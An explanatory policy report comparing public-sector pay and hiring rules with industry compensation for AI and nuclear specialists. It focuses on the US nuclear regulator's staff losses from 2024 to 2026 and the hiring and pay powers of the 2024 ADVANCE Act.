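# Government pay and the competition with industry for AI and nuclear experts

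## How public pay is set and why it falls behind industry

Some public bodies can't do their work without experts whom the firms they oversee also want to hire. A nuclear regulator needs engineers who can check a reactor design, and the companies that design and run reactors want the same engineers. A government unit that tests advanced AI models needs researchers who know how companies build them, most of whom already work for those companies. Private employers usually pay more in both fields. In nuclear power, a good pension and steady work can partly make up the difference. In AI, private pay has risen to several times the public salary, and sometimes far more.

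Public employers cannot simply raise their offers, because most governments pay by grade. Officials rank each job on a scale, and everyone at the same point on the scale gets the same pay, whatever another employer would offer them. The practice goes back to nineteenth-century campaigns to stop British ministers and American party bosses from giving public jobs to relatives and supporters. Britain began moving toward competitive examinations after the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, and the US Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, two years after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. Fixed salaries also made it harder for ministers who had lost control over hiring to favor people through pay.

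Fairness between employees became a separate reason later, when Congress wrote equal pay for equal work into the federal job classification law in 1923. Finance ministries like the system because one pay table covering more than a million people lets a government set most of its wage bill with a single decision a year, and it stops agencies from bidding against each other for staff. These reasons still hold. A regulator that paid one engineer three times as much as another doing the same work would soon have to explain how it chose whom to pay more.

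### The American, British and European pay tables

The General Schedule (GS), the pay table for most white-collar US federal employees, has 15 grades with ten steps in each. The job determines the grade, and employees move up the steps with time served, taking 18 years to go from the first to the tenth. The government then adds a percentage for the local labor market. *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages*, a pay sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a base range of $126,384 to $164,301 for the top grade, GS-15. The Washington supplement is 33.94%, which would bring the top step to about $220,000.

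It doesn't, because Congress has barred GS salaries from passing Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate table for senior political posts. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, has five levels:

| Executive Schedule level | 2026 rate |
| --- | --- |
| I | $253,100 |
| II | $228,000 |
| III | $209,600 |
| IV | $197,200 |
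| V | $184,900 |

OPM's pay table for Washington shows the effect of the ceiling. A GS-15 starts at $169,279 and gets $191,850 at step 5. Steps 6 to 10 all pay $197,200. Someone who reaches step 6 can work eleven more years and move up four steps, but their pay rises only when Level IV does.

A few posts have higher pay limits. Senior scientific and technical staff can earn up to $209,600, or $228,000 where OPM has certified the agency's appraisal system, under the 2026 rates in the Federal Register (2026). With that certification, their total pay for the year, including bonuses, can reach $292,300, the Vice President's official salary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has its own pay table but follows the GS closely. Its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, for the Dallas area, caps the top grade at $197,200, the same limit as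 the GS. The Commerce Department's AI testing unit, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also recruits under federal pay limits. It was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in March 2026.

The annual raise widens the pay gap with industry for scarce skills because nearly every occupation gets the same percentage. According to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, the President's executive order raised the whole General Schedule and the Executive Schedule ceilings by 1.0 percent. An accountant, a nuclear engineer and an AI researcher at the same grade all got that raise, although the markets for their skills had moved very differently. Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026) covered an August plan to hold most civilian pay flat in 2027, with exceptions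 for law enforcement. In September, members of both parties asked congressional leaders for a raise of at least 3.8 percent instead, according to Wagner's *Lawmakers call on leadership to override Trump's planned pay freeze* (2026).

Britain gives its departments more freedom over pay. Below the Senior Civil Service, each department sets its own salary ranges within limits that the center of government issues every year. An experienced specialist usually enters at Grade 7, on roughly £55,000 to £70,000, and Grade 6, the next grade up, pays about £10,000 to £15,000 more. The Senior Civil Service has three pay bands, the highest with a maximum of a little over £200,000, but very few technical specialists earn close to that. Departments can add an allowance for scarce skills on top of the grade salary, so they can pay a data scientist more without promoting the person into a management job.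 The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government unit that tests advanced AI models, uses such an allowance to roughly double some salaries.

EU institutions sort permanent officials into function groups, chiefly administrators and assistants, each with numbered grades and steps. The highest administrator step pays about €25,000 a month and is reserved for directors-general, who head whole departments. Specialists on fixed-term contracts are on a separate, lower pay scale. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about autumn 2025, found that recent vacancies at the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces EU law on AI models, paid $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they appear. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from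 the private sector.

### What industry pays

Most industry pay figures for AI are for total compensation, meaning salary plus bonus, shares, pension and other benefits. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a new government-sponsored laboratory, says that people who join an AI company straight from a PhD frequently get twice the pay cap that applies to most federal workers, and that senior researchers get five times the cap or more. At the 2026 cap of $197,200, that is nearly $400,000 for a new PhD and about $1 million or more for a senior researcher.

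Other figures fall in or above that range. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood put median pay for software engineers in the industry above $500,000 in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Their data comes from the pay-sharing site Levels.fyi. Senior AI engineers at Google in London can expect packages well over £1 million, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, which also uses Levels.fyi data.

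The averages across whole companies are higher still. Fore (2026) reported in February, in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, that OpenAI's share awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000. In November, Kabir (2026) reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, citing Anthropic's updated prospectus, that the average employee costs the company $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. Two months of that cost is more than a year's salary at the top of the General Schedule.

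These averages can mislead because they cover everyone from researchers to sales staff, a few very large grants pull them up, and they count shares at an accounting value that the employee may never collect. The biggest packages are even less useful to a recruiter. Meta reportedly recruited one researcher with a package of more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year, as Kabir noted. The median is a better guide to what an ordinary candidate gives up by choosing government. The Levels.fyi median is about two and a half times the federal cap.

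Nuclear pay looks quite different. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count for May 2024, the median US nuclear engineer earned about $127,000 and the median reactor operator a little over $120,000. In 2026 a federal employee at GS-13 in Washington, a normal grade for an experienced engineer, earns between $121,785 and $158,322, and the next grade goes up to $187,093. So the regulator's ordinary pay falls well within the market for its profession. (The comparison is rough. The Bureau's engineers include some who work for the government, the wage figures leave out overtime and most bonuses, which matter a great deal to operators on shifts, and Washington is an expensive place to live.)

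The pay gap for nuclear experts opens mainly at senior levels, where people reach the $197,200 ceiling just as they become most useful to industry. If a reactor company offered one of them $240,000, about 22 percent more, that person might leave, but the government could in principle match the offer with a bonus. Ordinary federal bonuses are too small to match a $1 million offer to an AI expert.

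Shares explain most of the difference between the two fields. A utility pays its engineers mainly from electricity revenue, and its shares do not multiply in value in a year or two. The leading AI companies pay largely in shares, which even a company with modest sales can do as long as investors believe in its future. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, OpenAI's share awards equaled 46.2% of its revenue, compared with 14.6% for Google and 5.9% for Facebook before they went public. A government has no shares to offer, so it would have to pay the whole amount in cash, using tax money from a budget that a legislature votes on. Reactor start-ups that pay partly in shares could make it somewhat harder for nuclear regulators to match industry pay too, though on present figures most of the profession still works for a salary.

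### The gap, item by item

British company law requires OpenAI to file accounts for its UK subsidiary, so its pay there can be broken down. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports an average of 110 staff during the year, £87.3 million in wages and salaries, £168 million in share awards, and £258 million in all. The middle column below divides each amount by 110. The right-hand column shows an invented civil servant on £100,000, which is more than almost anyone earns below the Senior Civil Service. It assumes a £2,000 bonus and an employer's pension contribution of about 29 percent of salary, the usual civil service rate.

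| Per person, per year | OpenAI UK, 2025 average | Civil servant on £100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | £794,000 | £100,000 |
| Bonus | no separate figure; any cash bonus probably falls under salary | £2,000 |
| Shares | £1,527,000 | none |
| Pension and other benefits | £25,000 | £29,000 |
| Total | £2,345,000 | £131,000 |

The OpenAI employee gets about eight times as much in salary and about eighteen times as much in total compensation. Salary accounts for less than a third of the £2.2 million gap in total compensation, so comparing only base salaries would miss most of it.

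The civil servant does better only on pension, and even there the £25,000 on the OpenAI side has to cover every other benefit too. The pension makes up more than a fifth of the civil servant's package. It is a real advantage for someone who plans to stay twenty years, but a 28-year-old researcher who expects to leave in three will probably value it at much less than it costs the government.

The OpenAI column is not typical of British AI researchers. The office was small and growing fast (its staff costs had been £60.7 million the year before). It employed commercial staff as well as researchers, and a few very senior hires could shift the average a lot. If the OpenAI total were halved, the ratio would still be about nine.

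OpenAI has also let employees sell shares privately, City AM reported. Staff can therefore get some of this money before any stock market listing, and a candidate weighing a public job has to take the shares into account.

### Obstacles other than pay

Even a candidate who accepts the salary has to get through the hiring process. For most US federal jobs, an agency must advertise the post, have personnel staff rate the applicants against fixed criteria, and let the manager choose only from the resulting list. Salvador and colleagues want to remove much of this process, but grant that its original purpose was to prevent favoritism. Congress and OPM have created two main ways around it. Direct hire authority lets an agency appoint any qualified person without the usual ranking, once OPM has found a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. OPM has allowed it for technical AI jobs through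 2028. Excepted service posts are outside the standard competitive process, so an agency can recruit a particular person. Both routes save time in choosing among candidates, but neither raises the salary by itself. Salvador and colleagues also say that finding suitable candidates is harder than choosing among them.

Even when an agency drops the ranking of applicants, many hiring steps remain, as a recent vacancy shows. In 2026 the NRC used direct hire to seek data scientists, some of them for work on AI, at salaries of $74,678 to $197,200. Applicants went into a pool, and the agency would read their résumés only when an office asked to fill a position. Those hired had to be US citizens, pass a drug test and undergo a background investigation. They could start before the investigation was finished only with a temporary waiver, which the agency might be unable to grant in time for people who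 had lived abroad for long periods. New staff then served a trial period of two years, or one year for eligible veterans.

Nationality rules shrink the pool of candidates most in AI, where a large share of researchers work outside their country of birth. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, according to Transformer. Its hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. AISI, by contrast, advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. That may be one reason it grew faster, but it also started with more than twice the AI Office's money, so the effect of the nationality rule alone is unknown.

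Owning shares can also make it harder to move into government because of conflict-of-interest rules. US law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, so an official with shares in an affected company must either stand aside from those matters or sell. Standing aside is impractical for someone whose whole job is to test that company's models, and selling can be difficult if the company is private and controls when staff may sell. Employees who leave also usually lose awards that have not yet vested, meaning that they have not served long enough to own them. An OpenAI or Anthropic researcher who enters government may therefore give up a large, partly earned sum as well as taking lower pay. The NRC likewise warned its data scientists that limits on owning securities might apply.

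Some experts choose jobs for reasons other than pay. The Federation of American Scientists points to leading industry researchers who have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries because they wanted to choose their own problems and publish the results. Salvador and colleagues argue that the federal government, by contrast, puts technical people off because it has a reputation as a slow and unrewarding place to work. Yet they also report more than 35,000 expressions of interest in one month for the US Tech Force, a new federal program of one- and two-year technical posts. Expressing interest requires no commitment, and the total does not show whether it includes any of the few people able to test the most advanced models. Still, it suggests that a short public job with a clear purpose appeals to more people than one would expect from the salary alone.

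### Special powers, separate agencies and contracted laboratories

Governments have tried three broad approaches to this problem. One is to keep the specialists in the civil service and give their agency special powers over hiring and pay. Examples include direct hire, excepted service, Britain's allowances and a range of American bonuses. According to Salvador and colleagues, US agencies can give awards of up to $10,000 a year, or $25,000 with OPM's approval, and annual bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval. But total pay for the year is also capped, for General Schedule staff at Level I of the Executive Schedule. A GS-15 with a salary of $197,200 in 2026 can therefore receive at most $55,900 more, about 28 percent of salary, which leaves room for a 25 percent bonus but not a 50 percent one. That is enough to compete with many offers from the nuclear industry,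 but total pay would still be below even a newcomer's package at an AI company.

To go further, an agency needs a special pay authority, which is a legal power to pay particular staff outside the normal table, usually up to a stated ceiling. The Pentagon has such a power for a limited number of "highly qualified experts", and Salvador and colleagues propose a version that would let the heads of other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms. Once such a power exists, agencies can use it quickly, and the people they hire under it can take part in official decisions like any other civil servant. Its weakness is that it depends on exceptions, which someone has to approve, defend to colleagues on ordinary pay, and sometimes get the legislature to renew.

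A government can also set up a separate agency, a public body with its own legal status and some freedom to set pay outside the civil service. Its specialists still work for the public, and the law can let the agency issue licenses and order a plant to shut down. Its freedom over pay varies widely. A finance ministry that has given up control of pay grades often still controls the total budget or the highest salaries, so the agency may still be unable to match industry pay.

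A contracted laboratory takes specialists off the public payroll. It works mainly for the government, but a university, company or non-profit employs the staff and sets their pay. In the United States, long-term arrangements of this kind take the legal form of a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. A government agency sponsors the center and chooses an organization to run it. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, which the California Institute of Technology manages, NASA sets the broad goals and the laboratory designs and operates spacecraft to meet them. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists think this works best when the sponsor decides what it wants to learn and leaves the laboratory to decide how. Sponsors find this hard in practice. The Department of Energy tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed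 them, and then drew complaints of micromanagement.

Setting up such a center takes about a year to a year and a half. The government announced its plan for a cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, in September 2014, which is a long time in AI. Such a center is also free from the General Schedule, but it still needs enough funding to pay higher salaries. The Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. That is around $186,000 per person for all expenses, including buildings and computers, which is less than the salary of one GS-15 at the ceiling. To compete with AI companies for senior researchers, a laboratory would need a sponsor willing to pay several times as much per person.

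A US agency that sponsors a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) must keep some expertise of its own. To create the center, the agency has to show that it knows enough to evaluate the center's work. Someone at the agency must be able to tell a good safety analysis from a poor one and act on that judgment, and that person is usually a civil servant on the ordinary pay table.

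## The US nuclear regulator's aging workforce

The NRC can offer most engineers close to the market rate, so pay alone does not explain its staffing troubles. Demand for its work also rises and falls sharply, because American companies have ordered reactors in bursts, decades apart. The agency has to hire and train reviewers ahead of each burst, when nobody knows how many of the planned reactors will go ahead. It misjudged that number in the 2000s, and the mistake still affects the age of its staff.

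### The expansion of the 2000s and the cuts that followed

In January 2007 the NRC was preparing for the largest wave of reactor applications since the 1970s. Power companies had announced plans for at least 29 reactors, and the agency expected 20 applications by September 2009, the first for new construction since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the NRC would have enough people to review them. GAO's *Human Capital* (2007) reported that about 16 percent of the staff could already retire immediately on a full pension, and that about 33 percent would be able to by fiscal year 2010. Over roughly the same period the NRC needed to grow from about 3,100 employees to nearly 4,000, so it had to hire 300 to 400 people a year.

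At first the NRC managed this well. It hired 371 people in fiscal 2006, far more than in earlier years, and an analysis of a 2004 staff survey ranked it the third-best federal agency to work for. The main threat then was the budget. Congress had temporarily held spending at the previous year's level, and the NRC told GAO that if this continued, it would have to cut hiring sharply and perhaps stop it.

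The agency hired its staff, but most of the expected reactors were never built. Companies filed most of the expected applications, then suspended or withdrew many of them as natural gas became cheap. Only two of the reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have started up. The Fukushima accident of 2011 also reduced the agency's workload, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2017). Eleven American reactors had closed since 2010 when GAO wrote its web page *Nuclear Energy*. Closures reduce the NRC's work and also hurt its finances, because fees from the companies it regulates fund most of its budget.

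GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) counted 587 fewer full-time posts at the NRC than at the 2011 peak. GAO accepted that the agency had to shrink, but criticized it for having no target for the size of its staff or its mix of skills beyond the two-year budget cycle, and no reliable way to record its employees' skills. The NRC could therefore cut too deeply in one specialty without noticing. It later extended its workload forecasts to five years and introduced yearly skills assessments, and GAO closed both of its recommendations.

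Budget limits also kept hiring low for many years. When an agency shrinks this way, its workforce gets older because few younger people join.

### The inspector general's audit of 2024

By 2024 a third of the NRC's staff was eligible to retire, the same share that GAO had forecast for 2010. Companies were planning reactors again, many of them smaller or of unfamiliar design, and the agency needed to grow again. *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, an independent watchdog inside the agency, examined whether the NRC could recruit and keep the people it needed. Auditors interviewed personnel staff, hiring managers and union representatives between November 2023 and June 2024. They also reviewed hiring records and surveys of current and departing employees, and compared the NRC's hiring speed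 with that of other mid-sized agencies.

Retention at the US nuclear regulator was judged to be good. In fiscal 2023, 199 people left, an attrition rate of 7.4 percent, which was within the federal norm of 7 to 9 percent. The main exception among technical staff was health physicists, who specialize in radiation protection and left at a rate of more than 10 percent.

Recruitment went less well, with the NRC hiring 281 people that year against a goal of 400. Its staff grew from 2,640 to 2,722, still short of the roughly 2,880 its budget allowed. The NRC took an average of 148 days to fill a post, from the day a manager identified the need to the new employee's first day. Other agencies averaged 101 days, and OPM sets a goal of 80. The NRC ranked 23rd out of 24 mid-sized agencies.

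The auditors attributed the delay to a cumbersome process and overworked personnel specialists, many of whom were themselves leaving. Most NRC jobs are in the excepted service, but the agency still ran hiring competitions much like those at other agencies. OPM suggested that the NRC make more use of the hiring flexibility it already had.

The audit also shows that the NRC knew little about why candidates turned it down. Its records listed 161 people who declined offers in fiscal 2023 but gave no usable reason for half of them, so it is unclear how many wanted more money and how many took another job during the five-month wait. The hiring times are also uncertain, because the tracking system recorded them for only about 65 percent of outside hires.

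In May 2026 the NRC reported that its average hiring time had fallen to 53 days. That count stops when the candidate accepts the job, before security clearance and the first day at work, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figure of 148 days.

### The loss of about 500 staff

The NRC had retained staff well, but according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026), it lost about 500 on net from July 2024 through June 2026, most of them through voluntary retirement.

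NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 shows that employees worked the equivalent of 1,790 full-time years in the first nine months of the fiscal year, or about 2,390 people on average. Over those months 357 people left and 72 joined, so the agency probably had roughly 2,300 employees by the end of June. Adding back GAO's 500 gives roughly 2,800 in July 2024. Commissioner Matthew Marzano called the 2026 total the lowest in well over a decade.

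The skills lost with them are harder to identify. GAO's summary mentions only staff "in various positions". At a public meeting in May 2026, the NRC's chief human capital officer, Jennifer Golder, said that many of those who left had long service and deep knowledge, and that a wave of senior leaders had retired or gone to industry (NRC, *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity*, 2026). She also said that two years earlier the NRC could not tell agency-wide who had completed any particular technical qualification. GAO had marked its recommendation on tracking skills as carried out in 2020, so the new system evidently had large gaps. The NRC has since combined the records of more than 80 qualification programs.

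There is better information on how people left. Slides for the same meeting, NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2026), give these totals, which include temporary staff:

| Type of departure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to April 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retirement | 117 | 195 | 144 |
| Resignation | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| Transfer to another agency | 55 | 9 | 2 |
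| Removal or end of appointment | 14 | 22 | 5 |
| Death | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 249 | 387 | 182 |

### Why people left

Age explains who was able to go, but it can't explain why so many went at once. If a third of the staff was retirement-eligible in 2024, that was about 900 people, of whom 117, or roughly one in eight, retired that year. Retirements then rose by two-thirds in 2025, and the first three months of 2026 brought more than the whole of 2024. The number of people eligible cannot have grown nearly that fast. (Many federal employees retire around New Year, so the early 2026 figure overstates the yearly rate, but the rise in 2025 covers a full year.)

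One cause of the departures is the deferred resignation program of 2025, a government-wide offer that let employees stop working, stay on the payroll for some months and then leave. The NRC reported that 112 of its staff accepted. 49 of them had left by the end of September and the other 63 by the end of December. Golder counts 510 permanent employees who left between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, so the program accounts for about 22 percent of them. It probably caused fewer departures than that, since some of those who accepted would have retired soon anyway.

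The effect of industry recruitment is much harder to measure. Resignations nearly tripled, from 57 in 2024 to 160 in 2025, but the published totals don't show how the agency classified the 112 people in the deferred resignation program. The number of ordinary resignations in 2025 could be anywhere from 48, if all 112 were counted as resignations, to 160, if all were counted as retirements. The low end of that range would be a decrease from 2024.

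Departures counted as retirements can also be moves to industry. A federal engineer who retires at 60 can collect a pension while earning a salary from a reactor company. The pension gives people a strong reason to stay until they qualify. After that, staying means giving up pension payments they could already collect, which makes a private job more attractive than the salary alone would suggest. NRC officials and most of the outside parties whom GAO interviewed said that competition from industry had become a bigger problem in recent years. They are well placed to know, but nobody has published a count of where the people who left went.

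Many employees also had reason to doubt that the agency wanted to keep them. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on NRC reform. It required the agency to reorganize and cut staff, though it acknowledged that new reactor licensing might need more people, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The President also fired a Democratic commissioner. Stephen Burns, who chaired the commission from 2015 to 2017, told Axios (2025) that he would "worry a bit about the morale". The NRC also brought staff back to the office, after its inspector general had listed telework among the measures that helped retain them.

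Mike King, the NRC's top career manager, said at the May 2026 meeting that uncertainty about the reorganization had been a major source of anxiety, and that it was easing now that staff knew the plan. Only 68 people left between April and June 2026, compared with 289 in the previous six months. This is consistent with King's view, but also with the simpler explanation that most of those who wanted to leave had already left.

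Reduced hiring accounted for a large part of the decline. Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026 the NRC hired 59 permanent employees, because a federal hiring freeze applied to it until January 2026, with exceptions for critical posts. At fiscal 2023 rates, it would have hired about 375 people over those sixteen months and lost about 265. It actually hired about 315 fewer than that and lost about 245 more. On this rough comparison, reduced hiring contributed somewhat more to the decline than increased departures.

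Some of the NRC's staff losses were deliberate. *Nuclear regulators signal shift to vigorous licensing* (E&E News) reports that David Wright, then the agency's chairman, described a policy of passive downsizing, in which the NRC would let attrition shrink the workforce and then see what it needed. This avoids layoffs, but employees decide who goes, and those with a pension and a marketable specialty find it easiest to leave. Other nuclear agencies shrank too. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons program, has lost more staff than it had gained through recent hiring.

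### How long it takes to replace an expert

Only the NRC teaches people to regulate reactors, so even hires who studied reactor physics at university need further training. New inspectors usually spend a year and a half to two years on courses and supervised inspections before they can work alone. Reviewers of license applications have to learn the regulations, the computer models that companies use to predict accidents, and the agency's past decisions on similar questions. Other nuclear oversight jobs also require long training. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (2026) reports that staff who oversee work at the Energy Department's nuclear cleanup sites need a year or more of training to qualify fully.

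Recent graduates mainly join through an 18-month apprenticeship, the Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network. Apprentices spend three months on the technical and legal basics, work in three parts of the agency for five months each, and then fill a gap in the organization. The groups that started in 2020, 2022 and 2024 produced 71 graduates. The NRC now recruits a group every year and planned for 30 apprentices in July 2026, who will finish around the start of 2028. Even at that pace, the program would need about 17 years to supply as many people as left in the sixteen months Golder described.

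The agency has to fill most senior gaps by promoting people or by hiring from industry, where the pay ceiling described earlier limits what it can offer. Before the recent losses, GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had already found that the NRC had difficulty hiring and keeping people who could license advanced reactors, and that it had never checked whether its recruitment and retention incentives worked.

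Courses don't teach everything an experienced reviewer knows. Someone who has followed a plant for twenty years may remember why the agency accepted an unusual safety calculation, and which of its questions the plant's owner struggled to answer. Most of the documents are on file, but a newcomer has to know there is something to look for. Golder said that losing so many leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum" and put heavy pressure on the remaining teams and supervisors. The NRC gave supervisors tools for collecting information from people before they left. These will have saved some of that knowledge, though people often don't know which of their memories will matter later.

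Training new staff also takes experienced employees' time, so a wave of retirements slows training just as the need for it grows. The NRC has tried to save time by letting people take an exam in place of 29 technical courses, and by giving credit for requirements that several qualifications share. Both measures help employees who already have the knowledge and want to move to another job inside the agency, but do much less for someone who has never reviewed a reactor.

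The NRC's forecasts of future staffing gaps left out people who leave for reasons other than retirement. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended including them, and it still listed that recommendation as open in April 2026. A new planning tool has been delayed several times and is now due in the last quarter of 2026. GAO found that the agency had barely used the hiring and pay powers Congress gave it in 2024, partly because it was waiting for that tool.

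### Faster reviews with fewer people

Supporters of a smaller NRC say it can do more with fewer staff. A statement at a May 2026 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) predicted that the agency would license more reactors, faster and with fewer people, because of efficiencies it had already been told to make. The agency has adopted review schedules of 12 or 18 months, in line with the President's order. The NRC (2026) also points to shorter environmental documents and to one environmental review, for the Triso-X nuclear fuel factory, that its staff completed with 40 percent fewer resources. Its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said AI was taking months off reviews (Graham, 2026).

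The claim is plausible. Much of a review consists of searching decades of technical documents, comparing an application with earlier ones and drafting standard text, and AI is good at all of these. Some of the old work was probably unnecessary, since the NRC wrote many of its rules for large reactors and has had to apply them to small ones with different hazards. When a license takes an extra year, the company pays another year of interest and salaries, and the public goes without the electricity.

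Still, the published examples measure time, pages and effort, and the 40 percent saving comes from a single environmental review of a factory. Environmental reviews consider effects on things like water, land and wildlife. The saving is weak evidence of what could be saved in the separate safety review, which assesses whether the plant could release radioactive material and whether its defenses would work. Safety reviews also depend much more on the specialists the NRC has been losing.

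Official review times can also fall without any reduction in the work. The NRC measures review time from the date it formally accepts an application. In February 2024 it told GAO that, when an application was incomplete, it would begin parts of the review before accepting it. This may be a sensible way to find problems early, but the official review time excludes that early work. A fair comparison would count all staff hours from the first meeting with the company to the final decision.

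Where reviews are faster, the smaller staff may not be the reason. The NRC changed its schedules, rules, software and organization around the time it lost people. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, told Axios that the agency had lost staff who would have carried out the changes meant to speed it up. If so, reviews might have sped up more without the departures. The agency may also have shifted effort to reviews from other work. Wright wanted to direct more resources toward licensing, and the NRC said it had dropped some low-priority work when people left under the 2025 program. It also failed to finish some reactor inspections in 2025, though it blamed that fall's government shutdown rather than a lack of inspectors.

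None of this shows that the quality of reviews has fallen, but quality is much harder to see than speed. A reviewer who misses a weak point in a reactor design saves time, and the mistake may not come to light for years, or ever if nothing tests that part of the design. Serious accidents are too rare to serve as a measure. The NRC could have a second team, ideally from outside the agency, repeat a sample of finished safety reviews without seeing the first team's conclusions, and compare the findings. It could also track how often companies have to correct errors after approval. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, already provides an outside check by examining reactor applications independently of the staff, but the President's order cut its personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires.

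The NRC's commissioners told senators in May 2026 that they were concerned about losing so many people while the workload grew, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Commissioner Bradley Crowell called it "an unsustainable dynamic", FedScoop reported. The White House has nevertheless proposed cutting another 196 full-time posts in fiscal 2027, or 7 percent of the total. That implies a cut from about 2,800 posts to about 2,600. The lower figure is still probably some 300 more than the number of people the NRC had in June 2026, so the agency could hire several hundred people even after the cut, if it could find them.

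## The hiring and pay powers Congress gave the nuclear regulator

The NRC should find hiring easier than most federal agencies do, because it has never had to use the standard process. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, it kept a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that let the old commission appoint staff without regard to the civil service laws. Most NRC jobs are already in the excepted service, which other agencies can use only in limited circumstances, for instance when OPM has approved it for a particular occupation.

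The Act gives the agency much less freedom over pay. Robertson's *New Nuclear Requires New Hiring at the NRC* (2024) explains that scientific and technical salaries cannot go above grade 18 of the General Schedule, a grade that Congress abolished in 1978, and that other staff must get General Schedule pay if they do comparable work. The NRC could hire almost anyone it chose, but could not pay them much more than another agency would.

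### The agency's own rules

The NRC made little use of its freedom to choose. Robertson reviewed its internal directives and found that they repeatedly mention the exemption and then set out procedures much like those of other agencies. The directive on hiring without competition covers only part-time jobs and student programs, so it offers no guidance to a manager who wants to recruit a particular reactor physicist.

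The NRC had some reason to copy the standard hiring rules. Open competition protects managers from accusations of favoritism. It also helps staff who want to transfer into ordinary civil service jobs, which they can do under an agreement that OPM makes with agencies whose merit systems resemble the standard one. But the standard rules also brought delays, and by 2023 the NRC was slower to hire than nearly every agency of its size.

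NRC managers wanted a faster way to hire, and in 2006 the agency applied to OPM for direct hire authority. OPM refused because that authority applies to the competitive service, and most NRC jobs are outside it. The NRC then wrote its own version, which let managers skip the usual ranking of applicants. It also copied OPM's restrictions on which occupations qualify, even though OPM had just said that its rules did not apply. A 2023 audit by the agency's inspector general found that staff, managers and directors were confused about which laws and policies governed the process.

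The NRC still uses this process of its own. NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, a set of written answers to a Senate committee in 2025, lists three vacancies labeled "Direct Hire Notice", for reactor inspectors, project managers and project engineers. The notice for project engineers stayed open for six months. The NRC seems to have used the same process for its 2026 data scientist jobs, since their top salary was the ordinary ceiling of $197,200.

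In 2024 Congress gave the NRC a direct hire power with a higher pay limit, which is easy to confuse with the agency's own direct hire process. When the senators asked how the agency was using the new hiring and pay powers, the NRC replied that it had made 27 hires "using direct hire authorities" since October 2024, but did not say which authorities. GAO later found that the agency had not hired anyone under the new law by July 2026, so the 27 hires almost certainly came through the agency's own process.

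### What the 2024 law allows

Section 502 of the ADVANCE Act, now 42 U.S.C. 2201b, gives the new powers to the NRC's chairman, who must delegate them to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career manager. The act became law in July 2024 as part of *Public Law 118-67* (2024). The table summarizes the section's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal library.

| Power | Who can benefit | Limits |
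| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct hire, permanent | New recruits to "covered positions" | 210 people at any one time; salary up to Executive Schedule level III |
| Direct hire, temporary | New recruits to covered positions | 20 appointments a year, for up to four years each; salary up to level III |
| Setting pay outside the General Schedule | Anyone in a covered position, whenever hired | Salary up to level III; no limit on numbers |
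| Hiring bonus | People recruited through the new direct hire power | One payment of up to $25,000 |
| Performance bonus | Employees with an exceptional year | Up to $25,000, once in five years |

A position is covered if it requires highly specialized skills to meet a critical need in licensing or oversight. The executive director can also designate any other position as necessary for the agency to do its work on time. That could include a lawyer, a data scientist or a recruiter, so the definition is unlikely to stop the NRC from using the powers where it wants to.

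The law is stricter about who can benefit from these powers. Direct hires must be "exceptionally well-qualified", and their salaries must match their experience, which rules out paying a new graduate at level III. The NRC must spread the appointments across entry, middle and senior levels as far as practicable. Members of the Senior Executive Service, who run the agency's offices and divisions, are excluded from all of the powers.

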